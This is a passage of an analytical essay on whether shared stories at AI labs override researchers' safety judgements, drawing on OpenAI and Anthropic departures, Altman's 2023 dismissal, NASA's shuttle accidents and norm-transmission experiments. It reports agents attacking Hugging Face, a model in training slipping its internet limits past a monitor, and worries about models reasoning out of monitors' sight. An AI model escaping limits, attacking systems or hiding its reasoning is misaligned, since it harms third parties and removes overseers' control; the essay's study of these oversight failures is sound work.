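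Robinson also told the journalist Ezra Klein, as Infobae reports, that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about its models while it continued to train and deploy them. Here the company announced the danger itself, whereas in other kinds of override a concern gets lost or nobody voices it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the moment called for extreme caution. Publishing a warning may even make it easier to go ahead, if staff come to feel that describing a risk in a report is enough to deal with it. Robinson's job put him in a good position to see whether this happened, but his remark to Klein doesn't establish that it did.

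He cites no specific launch that went ahead against a particular researcher's advice. Press reports of his essay mention none, although someone who had overseen 12 safety reports might be expected to know of one. He may not be free to discuss such a case, or there may not have been one. He does cite incidents at OpenAI, but the company had already disclosed them.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* says Robinson explained the technical teams' work to outsiders and was not a programmer or data scientist himself. That makes him a better witness to how OpenAI handled warnings than to how dangerous its models were. It also describes him as more credible than many critics because he didn't believe predictions of catastrophe when he joined the company in 2023, though it adds that three years there may have given him some of the industry's assumptions. He hired a public relations firm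 to handle the attention his departure would attract, but says the decision to speak was entirely his own.

### What OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack

Robinson's main example of failure is the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, the company's agents attacked from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

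So a week passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of who had carried it out. If nobody at the company knew during that week what the agents had done, nobody could have judged that they had become unsafe, and no shared story is needed to explain why. An override is more likely to have happened earlier, when staff decided that the test was safe to run. To show that it did, we would need evidence that somebody had doubted the precautions, and to know what answer they got. Press reports of Robinson's essay present the attack as an example of a failure, not of an ignored warning.

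OpenAI then strengthened its security but soon had to report another failure. According to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an account of the essay in the Israeli newspaper Globes, a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. This time the monitoring system alerted staff, but it failed to shut the model down automatically, as it should have. Robinson also mentions that Anthropic has admitted switching off some of its safeguards by mistake through incorrect settings. He sees such errors as the result of working fast and flexibly, rather than as unusual lapses at one company.

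The second failure can support either side. The security fixes OpenAI made after July weren't good enough, which is what Robinson would expect from a company that relies on trial and error. But OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after staff received a warning, whereas NASA's managers kept waiving their own launch constraint. The pause suggests that escaped agents had not become as normal at OpenAI as eroded O-rings had at NASA.

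### Who speaks and who doesn't

Except for the GPT-4o update and the dates of the July attack, most of this evidence comes from people who left, and they are unlikely to be typical. If a well-run lab has 1,000 researchers and only 1 in 100 thinks it reckless, there could still be ten public resignations. We need to know how many of the researchers who stayed would agree with those who left.

News reports can also make the number of safety resignations look larger than it is. Infobae counts at least 14 senior departures from OpenAI in 2026, but these include people who ran operations and products. One Entrepreneur article reported both Sharma's departure from Anthropic and that of Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans. Playtech mentions accusations that some public resignations were part of a coordinated campaign for government intervention.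 The people concerned deny this.

One piece of evidence does come from people who stayed. In July 2026, according to Infobae, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking the government for rules to slow the development of AI. The letter made their worries public, so colleagues who shared them could see that they weren't alone. But someone could sign it and still support every release OpenAI had made, because an employee who believes the race rationale has good reason to want the government to slow everyone down.

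Confidentiality limits what current employees can say about unreleased models and internal arguments, and former employees have faced limits too. From at least 2019, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. This ended after Kokotajlo refused to sign and the practice became public in 2024. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Justified or not, the dismissals may make others more careful about what they say. These restrictions probably hide some cases in which leaders ignored a sound warning.

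Other gaps in the record make the labs look worse than they are. Neither a researcher nor her company has much reason to publicise her objection to a launch if nothing bad happens, or if a manager listens and quietly fixes the problem. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and testers may have felt that something was off about several of them. We heard about their unease about the April 2025 update only because the launch went wrong. Without the other cases, we can't tell how often such a feeling is right.

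### How the cases compare

The table grades each case by whether the decision would probably have been different without a shared story or norm.

| Case | Who judged what | What the lab did, and the reason given | Quality of the evidence | Override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI launched it because trial users liked it | Good: OpenAI's own account, though without names or numbers | Probably, by the norm of trusting measurements, but the judgement was vague |
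| Superalignment, to May 2024 | Leike thought that safety was losing out to products | OpenAI reportedly withheld promised computing power; Leike blamed products | Fair: a senior witness and a press report, with one side's explanation | Not shown; money could explain it |
| Sharma, February 2026 | He found it hard to let values govern actions | He named no decision | Weak: a general letter | Impossible to tell |
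| Coxon, September 2026 | He thought that both labs were gambling with people's lives | Both kept training new models; Anthropic cites its rivals | Weak: his public accusation, with little about how the labs decided | Not shown; they may have disagreed about acceptable risk |
| Robinson, October 2026 | He thought that OpenAI took too little care | OpenAI kept launching models; it says it slows down when it needs to | Fair: a senior insider, but no named launch | Possible, through optimism about later fixes; overwork could also explain it |
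| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Robinson criticised OpenAI afterwards; his essay, as reported, mentions no earlier warning | OpenAI contained the agents once it had traced the attack to them | Good on the dates, second-hand on Robinson's criticism | Not shown; ignorance could explain the delay |

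## Do money and management authority explain it better?

Money could explain the decisions in several of the AI lab cases without any shared story. The strongest rival explanation is that money and management authority explain all of them. On this view, leaders decide what they want, employees go along because of their pay and shares, and managers can dismiss anyone who refuses. Someone then adds a story to make the decision look principled.

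This explanation relies only on motives that nobody doubts exist. It explains why different labs give similar rationales, since they all have investors and competitors, and why a rationale can survive when the facts behind it change. If it is right, labs with the same incentives but different stories would make the same decisions. Two episodes at OpenAI are useful tests because the people involved have described their motives, some under oath.

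### Five days without Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI said that its independent directors owned no shares in the company and that Altman held none directly.

The board did not say that any model was unsafe. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman that the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She doubted that the directors could trust what Altman told them just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that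 Altman told different people opposite things. Altman denied trying to deceive the board.

One allegation did concern safety. Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, had raised the matter in a 52-page memo to the independent directors. But in a 2025 deposition he said he had relied on Murati's account and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

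The board told employees little about its reasons for firing Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. McCauley testified that the directors also heard reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Fortune (2023) reported that over 500 employees soon signed a letter telling the directors to resign because they lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Eventually 95 per cent of staff signed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, and Altman returned after five days.

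### Why almost everyone signed

Employees had a good financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Suppose an employee had $1 million of shares to sell, and thought the sale was 90 per cent likely to go ahead if Altman returned and 30 per cent likely if he didn't. His return would be worth $600,000 to her on average. But if her signature, one of more than 700, raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point, signing would be worth only $600 to her. The sale is therefore a better explanation of why she would want Altman back than of why she would sign.

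She risked very little by threatening to leave, though, because Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, had promised jobs to all the staff. Once hundreds of her colleagues had signed, refusing probably took more courage than signing.

Employees said they were defending the mission, but so did the board. By Sutskever's account, the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Helen Toner, another director, replied that it would be consistent. Because both sides cited the mission, their appeals to it don't explain which side won. Beliefs about what the mission required may still have mattered, because someone who thinks OpenAI itself must build AGI will find its collapse much harder to accept than someone who only wants AGI to be safe.

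Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and within days signed the letter demanding his return. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares, and that at the time he definitely did not think OpenAI's destruction would serve its mission. His testimony is evidence that at least one person acted on belief. But he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and his lawyer stopped him from saying how large it was.

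Some of the people who apparently didn't sign also had money at stake. Transformer names four, all known for their concern about safety: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. Leike did, however, call on the board to resign. Their beliefs could explain why they acted differently from colleagues with similar incentives, but we don't know how many equally worried people signed.

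Money, loyalty to Altman and reluctance to stand out were probably enough to explain what most employees did. So this doesn't look like a case of a shared story overriding a safety judgement, especially as the directors' main complaint was about Altman's honesty. Musk's lawsuit didn't settle anyone's motives either, because it was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

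Management authority is a weaker explanation than money here. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but he won while holding no office because employees were willing to follow him and Microsoft was willing to hire them. If leaders depend this much on their staff's consent, what the staff believe matters, and that week Altman's side told them there had been a coup while the board told them almost nothing.

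### The price of criticising OpenAI

The exit agreements that OpenAI used until 2024 show the influence of money more directly. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested (already earned) shares. OpenAI could also exclude them from the sales where they could exchange shares for cash.

The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it released most of them from the promise.

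According to Transformer, Kokotajlo said he gave up his shares so he could criticise OpenAI in future. He estimated that they made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, though the company later let him keep them. So some people will give up money to speak freely, but few would risk that much.

The policy change is also a rough experiment, because it altered the incentive to keep quiet but not OpenAI's shared stories. Less than two weeks later, 11 current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI's dangers. The four who still worked there signed anonymously. This suggests that money and fear for their jobs had been keeping people quiet, although the publicity about the agreements may also have encouraged them to speak up. The agreements help explain why outsiders had heard so few objections, but not why leaders rejected the objections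 they heard, since those came from people who hadn't left yet.

### Three dismissals in 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They wanted the company to preserve monitorability, the ability to check what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought (the notes it writes as it works through a problem). They feared new designs would let models do more reasoning without writing it down.

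The two sides agree on much of what happened. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique of this kind, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this, but Greenblatt was helping METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigate the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information with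 outsiders.

In Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, Korbak, Balesni and Wang say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove that access, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

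On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that those norms now seemed to be shifting. They asked OpenAI to admit outside auditors as promised, keep its models monitorable and let safety staff talk openly with outsiders. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

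OpenAI replied the next day that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, it also referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but didn't explain what this was (The Indian Express, 2026). OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

We can learn little from these denials. As Understanding AI points out, OpenAI would have a strong incentive to deny retaliation if it had retaliated, and dismissed employees have their own reasons to deny breaking rules. Both sides' earlier conduct is more informative. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. That fits OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism. But OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he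 says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Money and management authority can explain the dismissals without a shared story, whichever side is right. If OpenAI's account is true, it was protecting a valuable trade secret. If the researchers' account is true, it removed people who were campaigning against a profitable design. The norm at issue was that safety staff could talk freely to outside experts. That norm favoured caution, and by the researchers' account, management overrode it.

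Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations, so management's power to dismiss people may be silencing others too.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. We can't infer from the agreements why OpenAI dismissed the three.

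### Stories meant for outsiders

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. They called this "myth and ceremony". A school, for example, might keep careful records of its teachers' qualifications but seldom check what happens in its classrooms. The records make the school look legitimate, while inspecting lessons closely might show that the teaching is poor. Meyer and Rowan called this separation between formal structure and daily work "decoupling".

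A lab's safety framework could work in the same way, reassuring customers, regulators and new recruits without changing what engineers do. In that case the story of a careful lab would not override anyone's safety judgement, because nobody inside would be acting on it. Decisions would depend on money and management authority, and outsiders would have trouble seeing this.

California makes an accusation of this kind in a lawsuit filed on the day OpenAI signed with the four assessors. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs", in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that agents had escaped. No court has tested these claims, and the signs could point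 to a shared belief only if staff saw and ignored them.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are evidence that its safety policy isn't purely ceremonial, because a company that only wanted to look careful would have little reason to stop training its best models. The outside assessments are harder to judge. Meyer and Rowan would expect a company with a ceremonial safety policy to avoid close inspection, and OpenAI has invited some. But Mowshowitz reports limits on what Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

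### Taking the money with a clear conscience

Stories can also matter to well-paid employees. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people usually avoid harming others because they would condemn themselves for it, but they can switch off this self-condemnation. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways of doing it. People can point to a worthy purpose, compare themselves with someone worse, use a mild name for what they are doing, or play down the harm. They can hold their boss responsible or spread the responsibility over a group. They can also blame the victims or think of them as less than human.

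Most of these have counterparts at a lab. Saying "someone less careful will win" compares the lab with someone worse, and saying "we'll fix it in the next update" plays down the harm. A reviewer can tell herself that the chief executive makes the final decision, and the chief executive can tell himself that the committee approved it. But a reason that eases someone's conscience can still be correct. For example, a rival might really do more damage.

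In 1975 Bandura and two colleagues tested part of the theory by asking students to punish teams for bad decisions with what the students believed were electric shocks. The students chose much stronger shocks after overhearing the experimenters describe a team in dehumanising terms than after hearing it praised. They also chose stronger shocks when they thought their choices would be averaged with other people's. The students' incentives were the same throughout, so a description alone changed how much harm they were willing to do. Approving a model is very different from giving a shock, because the harm is uncertain and the victims are unknown.

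A later study, published in 2005 by Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo, fits the idea that the story comes after the behaviour. It found that execution team members at three American prisons gave more moral justifications for the death penalty than other guards did. They may have come to believe in the death penalty because they worked on executions, but they may also have volunteered because they already believed in it.

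Whether a story has overridden a researcher's judgement depends partly on whether she accepted it before or after her decision. Suppose a reviewer's shares will rise if her lab releases a model that she thinks is unsafe. If she approves it for the money and later tells herself that a rival would have done worse, the story didn't affect her decision. But perhaps the money alone wouldn't persuade her, and she approves the model only because she already believes what the lab says about its rivals. In that case the story did override her judgement, even though she wouldn't have approved the model without the money either.

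### Telling the explanations apart

Money and mission are especially hard to separate at OpenAI because building AGI takes enormous computing power, which costs money, so anything that earns money can be said to serve the mission. OpenAI's lawyers used this argument at the Musk trial when they asked Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at the company, whether she understood that AI development needed massive computing power. She replied that commercial products needed it but the mission did not necessarily need it, according to The Mendocino Voice.

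Decisions that cost a lab money can help answer this question. Anthropic's postponed training run and OpenAI's cancelled release suggest that short-term revenue doesn't determine every decision, although both companies may have hoped to protect their reputations or avoid regulation. But these decisions were cautious. To show that a shared story can override a safety judgement without a financial motive, we would need a decision that was both risky and unprofitable. The GPT-4o update comes closest, because OpenAI launched it without waiting even though a week's delay would have cost the company little.

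We could also compare people who have money at stake with people who don't. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group that would approve the same risky release.

| Group | If money decides | If the story decides | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns shares and believes the story | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Owns shares, doubts the story | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Owns no shares, believes the story | 20% | 80% | 20% |
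| Owns no shares, doubts the story | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Most of a lab's staff are in the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result, so studying them alone can't show which explanation is right. Kokotajlo was in the second row, and outside assessors may be in the fourth. The third would include people in universities or government who accept the case for racing. Comparing the rows would still be imperfect, because owning shares gives people a reason to believe the story. It would be better to ask staff what they believed before they joined.

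OpenAI and Anthropic have similar incentives but different stories. OpenAI emphasises putting AI in many people's hands and building up society's defences, as societies did for driving with better roads and seat belt laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Anthropic emphasises setting an example from the frontier. But both have weakened earlier pledges to pause, and both protect their designs. When Anthropic agreed to give METR employee-like access, it told staff not to share model architectures, according to the Hindustan Times. The similarity suggests that commercial incentives matter more than either story when a lab decides what to keep secret.

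The labs differ more in how much else they let outsiders see. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers office space, hardware and internal tools, while OpenAI gives assessors what it considers necessary for each evaluation. Anthropic's shared story could explain the difference, but so could its commercial interests, since a company that markets itself as the careful choice has more to gain from inspection.

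Money explains less convincingly why people who fear AI agree to build it. Mowshowitz reports that Balesni, while still working at OpenAI, wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Few people would accept that risk to their own families for a salary, unless they thought that their work reduced the danger or that AI would arrive whatever they did. Pay can make such a belief more attractive, and leaders can give it more weight by repeating it and promoting those who share it. If leaders can choose whichever of their employees' sincere beliefs suit the business, they don't need to invent a story after each decision.

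## Why do an organisation's stories outlast its members?

Leaders who rely on their employees' beliefs must plan for employees leaving. A researcher who joins OpenAI today won't work with Sutskever, Leike or Schulman, but she may well hear the same case for releasing models in steps that their colleagues heard. She might have reached that view on her own, or she may have learned it from colleagues or from the forms she fills in. She may also meet only people who believe it because those who didn't have left.

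### Handing down a false norm

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published an experiment on whether a group can keep a false belief after everyone who started it has left. They sat people in a dark room, showed them a point of light and asked how far it moved. The light was fixed, but a fixed light seems to drift when there is nothing nearby to compare it with, and people who are unsure of the distance tend to rely on each other's answers. Volunteers who heard no planted answers said about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell planted confederates who said 15 or 16 inches, then replaced them one at a time with new volunteers. Soon volunteers were teaching newcomers an exaggerated distance, though it was shorter than the confederates' figure.

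The exaggeration lasted for several generations after the last confederate left, with one member replaced in each generation. But it shrank quickly, because each newcomer gave slightly lower estimates than the people he had learned from. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that the exaggeration faded because it was so implausible. People's estimates normally spread over about 7 inches, while the confederates had kept theirs within one inch. In the 1970s they ran their own version with groups of four teenage boys, each of whom made 30 estimates per generation. In some groups the confederates' answers ranged from 9 to 15 inches, and in others from 15 to 21. Groups without confederates settled on a range of 2 to 8 inches.

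| Generation after the last confederate left | Estimates still within 9–15 inches | Estimates still within 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 63% |
| Second | 83% | 28% |
| Fourth | 72% | 5% |
| Sixth | 37% | 1% |
| Eighth | 27% | 2% |

By the fourth generation, nobody in the groups had met a confederate. Groups that had started with the moderate norm still gave answers within its range almost three-quarters of the time, while the extreme norm had nearly disappeared. The experiment was small, with two groups for each norm, and the boys were strangers who had no reason to care about the answer.

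Karl Weick and David Gilfillan found a similar contrast in 1971 with a more demanding task. Three players who couldn't communicate each had to choose a number so that their total matched a target. The experimenters taught the first players either an easy method or a difficult one, then replaced one player at a time over 11 generations. Players had dropped the difficult method by the fourth generation but kept the easy one to the end, even though other methods would have worked just as well.

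These results suggest that a norm lasts if nothing in newcomers' own experience contradicts it. In the dark room, each newcomer could see that the light wasn't moving 15 inches. At a lab, nobody sees what would have happened if the company had paused last year, so newcomers have little experience that could correct the claim that a careless rival would have taken over.

A norm can also last because it is reasonable. MacNeil and Sherif call a norm arbitrary to the extent that it differs from the one people would form under present conditions if nobody taught them. New researchers might look at the competition and conclude for themselves that a pause would be dangerous. If so, the race rationale is more like the 4-inch estimate than the 15-inch one, and it can last without being taught.

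Membership of an organisation seems to make people hold on to a norm for longer. In *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, the sociologist Lynne Zucker (1977) used the same kind of light but changed how people understood their situation. Some thought they were just working with another person, others thought they belonged to an organisation, and in a third version one of them also held a titled office in it. The greater the degree of organisation, the more people passed on the planted norm, kept to it and resisted attempts to change it. People may treat a stranger's answer of "12 inches" as an opinion, but hear the same answer from an office-holder as the way things are done. A real job title may have a larger effect than one invented for an experiment, though real employees also have more chances to find out that a norm is wrong.

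### The second shuttle

On 1 February 2003, 17 years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts as it returned to Earth. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing 82 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". NASA had made many changes after Challenger. The redesigned booster joints did not cause the second accident, but the other reforms were less effective.

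| Problem before Challenger | What NASA changed | What was still wrong by 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff had little influence | It created a safety office at headquarters | The office lacked direct authority, and each space flight centre kept its own safety staff under its director |
| Managers treated an experimental vehicle as routine transport | It stopped describing the shuttle as "operational" in the way an airliner is | It still planned as if the shuttle could fly on or near any date it set |
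| Warnings got lost on the way up | It moved control of the programme to headquarters and altered its flight reviews | Later managers undid some changes, and summaries still left out engineers' doubts |

Most of the top people had changed too. NASA had appointed new directors at its three human space flight centres after Challenger, and by 2003 it had new leaders in Washington. It had also cut the shuttle workforce, including contractors, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, a fall of 42 per cent. Some engineers probably worked there through both accidents, so the turnover wasn't complete, unlike in the dark room.

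NASA treated the foam much as it had treated the O-rings. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit it, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and NASA came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece damaged part of a booster. Managers classified this as less serious than earlier losses of foam from the same place, and they postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They then asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which was hard to do without seeing them. The engineers had to prove that there was danger, as engineers had on the night before the Challenger launch.

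In one respect the situation had become worse by the time of the Columbia accident. Before Challenger, booster engineers had written increasingly worried memos about O-rings, and managers had rejected or lost engineers' safety judgements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no similar trail of memos about foam. Few people seem to have formed a safety judgement about the foam until Columbia's last flight was already in the air.

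The Board concluded, persuasively, that NASA couldn't solve its problems just by replacing people. But this doesn't show that the old managers had taught the new ones to ignore damage. The new managers were under similar pressure, so they may have invented the same excuses themselves. The shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA was trying to meet a deadline for the International Space Station. The report also doesn't independently support Vaughan's theory of normalised deviance, because, according to NASA's history of spaceflight, she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents.

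NASA's confidence in itself is better evidence of an inherited story. The Board traced the agency's "can-do" attitude to the Apollo programme of the 1960s, when NASA put people on the moon and, at its peak, received almost 4 per cent of the federal budget. From the early 1970s its share was about 1 per cent or less. An agency with that budget and an ageing shuttle would hardly have come to see itself as a "perfect place" for human space flight, as the Board put it. People at NASA still held this belief after it had become arbitrary by MacNeil and Sherif's definition.

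### How paperwork carries a story

Once an organisation builds a story into its procedures, new members can learn it without hearing it from anyone. Zucker (1987) writes that institutional patterns are like rules and belong to formal structures that don't depend on particular people. Before the shuttle first flew, NASA budgeted for replacing damaged heat-shield tiles. Anyone who later worked with that budget learned from it that damaged tiles were a cost to plan for.

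Suppose a manager at an AI lab believes that rivals are close behind, so she adds a line to the release form for the cost of each week's delay. She leaves, and the rivals fall further behind. Three years later, staff still fill in the line, but the form has no line for what they could learn from another week of testing. A tester with doubts about the model has to argue against the cost figure at the release meeting, although nobody there remembers why the form includes it.

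Metrics can have the same effect. If a dashboard shows user growth every morning but odd behaviour only once a quarter, new staff will learn that growth matters more. Promotion works more slowly. If a lab promotes people for launching products, after a few years it will have managers whose careers suggest that launching was right, and they will choose whom to promote next. Onboarding may have a large effect because recruits hear the official reasons before they know enough to question them. A founding document gives people language to use in a dispute but may not resolve it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, both sides cited the company's mission.

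The same methods can preserve caution. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let testers' impressions block a launch. That rule probably won't outlast the people who remember the mistake if it depends on managers' memories, but it has a good chance if the launch form now requires someone to record and answer those impressions.

There is some evidence that company cultures last this long. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied a very large set of companies and found that those with strong or weak cultures tended to stay that way over the next decade. Stable differences between companies accounted for most of the variation, and Li and colleagues attribute these differences to influences around the time of founding. However, other stable features of a company, such as its line of business, could produce the same pattern. Anthropic has also existed for only about half a decade,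 and an AI lab changes more in two years than most companies do in ten.

### When the doubters leave

Belief in a story can also become more common in an organisation without anyone teaching it. Suppose a lab has 100 staff, and half of them doubt its shared story. Each year 20 per cent of the doubters leave, but only 5 per cent of the believers. The lab fills every vacancy, and 30 per cent of recruits are doubters. If nobody changes their mind, the lab has about 44 doubters after one year, down from 50.

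In the first year, 10 doubters and an average of 2.5 believers leave. Of the 12.5 recruits, 3.75 are doubters, so the number of doubters falls from 50 to 43.75. If D is the number of doubters this year, the number next year is

0.8D + 0.3 × [0.2D + 0.05(100 − D)] = 0.845D + 1.5

The first term is the number of doubters who stay, and the square brackets contain the number of people who have to be replaced. The number of doubters falls to about 27 after five years and about 17 after ten, even though nobody changes their mind. It levels off at 1.5/0.155, or just under 10.

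Unequal departures reduce the number of doubters more than biased hiring does. If half of all recruits were doubters, unequal departures alone would reduce their number to 20, whereas biased hiring alone would reduce it to 30 if everyone left at the same rate. The two effects multiply. The odds that a recruit is a doubter are 3 to 7, and doubters stay a quarter as long as believers (five years on average, against 20), so the long-run odds are 3 to 28.

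At the start, a release panel of five people chosen at random would have a 3 per cent chance of including no doubters. That chance would rise to 20 per cent after five years and to 58 per cent once only 10 doubters were left. Panels that did include a doubter would often have just one, and Asch found that people resist a majority much better with an ally. The lab's leaders would see agreement grow every year and might think they had answered the doubters' objections.

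The model leaves out growth, which matters at AI labs. If the lab grew by half each year, with the same departure rates and mix of recruits, doubters would again fall to about 27 per cent of staff in five years. But they would level off at about 25 per cent instead of 10, because so many staff would be new. Rapid growth can even end a norm. MacNeil and Sherif describe how enlisted men in the US Army used to address officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" A year into the Second World War, the army had taken in so many civilians that only a few old soldiers still did it.

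### Do doubters leave AI labs faster?

Labs don't publish departure rates for people who doubt their story, so we can't put real numbers into the model. The known cases fit its prediction. Four employees known for their concern about safety apparently didn't sign the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. At least three of them, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Leike, had left OpenAI by the following summer. But their names come from an article about safety researchers leaving the company, which was likely to feature people who had left. For a comparison, we would also need to know how many of the hundreds who signed had left by then.

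The more recent cases have the same weakness. Robinson and Coxon, who resigned, and the three people OpenAI dismissed were all critics, but people who leave a lab for a better salary rarely make the news.

Some doubters join another lab. Leike and Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Someone who rejects OpenAI's story may believe Anthropic's, so moves like these could make each lab more uniform while the industry stays as divided as before. Doubting a lab's story is also different from fearing AI. Amodei fears AI more than many of its users do, but he is a believer in the model's sense because he accepts his company's reasons for building it.

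Selection hasn't removed everyone at OpenAI who is worried. Hundreds of employees signed the July 2026 letter asking for rules to slow AI down, two years after the Superalignment team broke up. People can also change their minds, which the model rules out. Everyone hears about events like the attack on Hugging Face at once, and these events may create more doubters in a week than a lab loses in a year.

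### Recruits who already know the story

The model's other assumption is that most recruits already believe. One reason to expect this is that many safety researchers learn the field's ideas before any lab hires them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of people who share moral convictions and views about what counts as knowledge. Its core ideas are effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and AI safety itself.

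"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" identifies four ways in which the AI safety community develops and passes on its ideas: careers advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read on a forum that powerful AI is a few years away, see a forecast that appears to confirm it, and then get advice to work at a lab. She would already know the community's ideas on her first day and need little onboarding. The forum and the careers adviser would remain after her colleagues left, so a lab that lost all its safety staff could replace them with people who had learned the same ideas.

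*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on this study to warn that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that a close network with its own jargon risks becoming a monoculture in which everyone makes the same mistakes. The code would require researchers to publish their materials and document how others tried to find fault with them, so that outsiders can check. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the related point that, by building their own intellectual world outside the universities, researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

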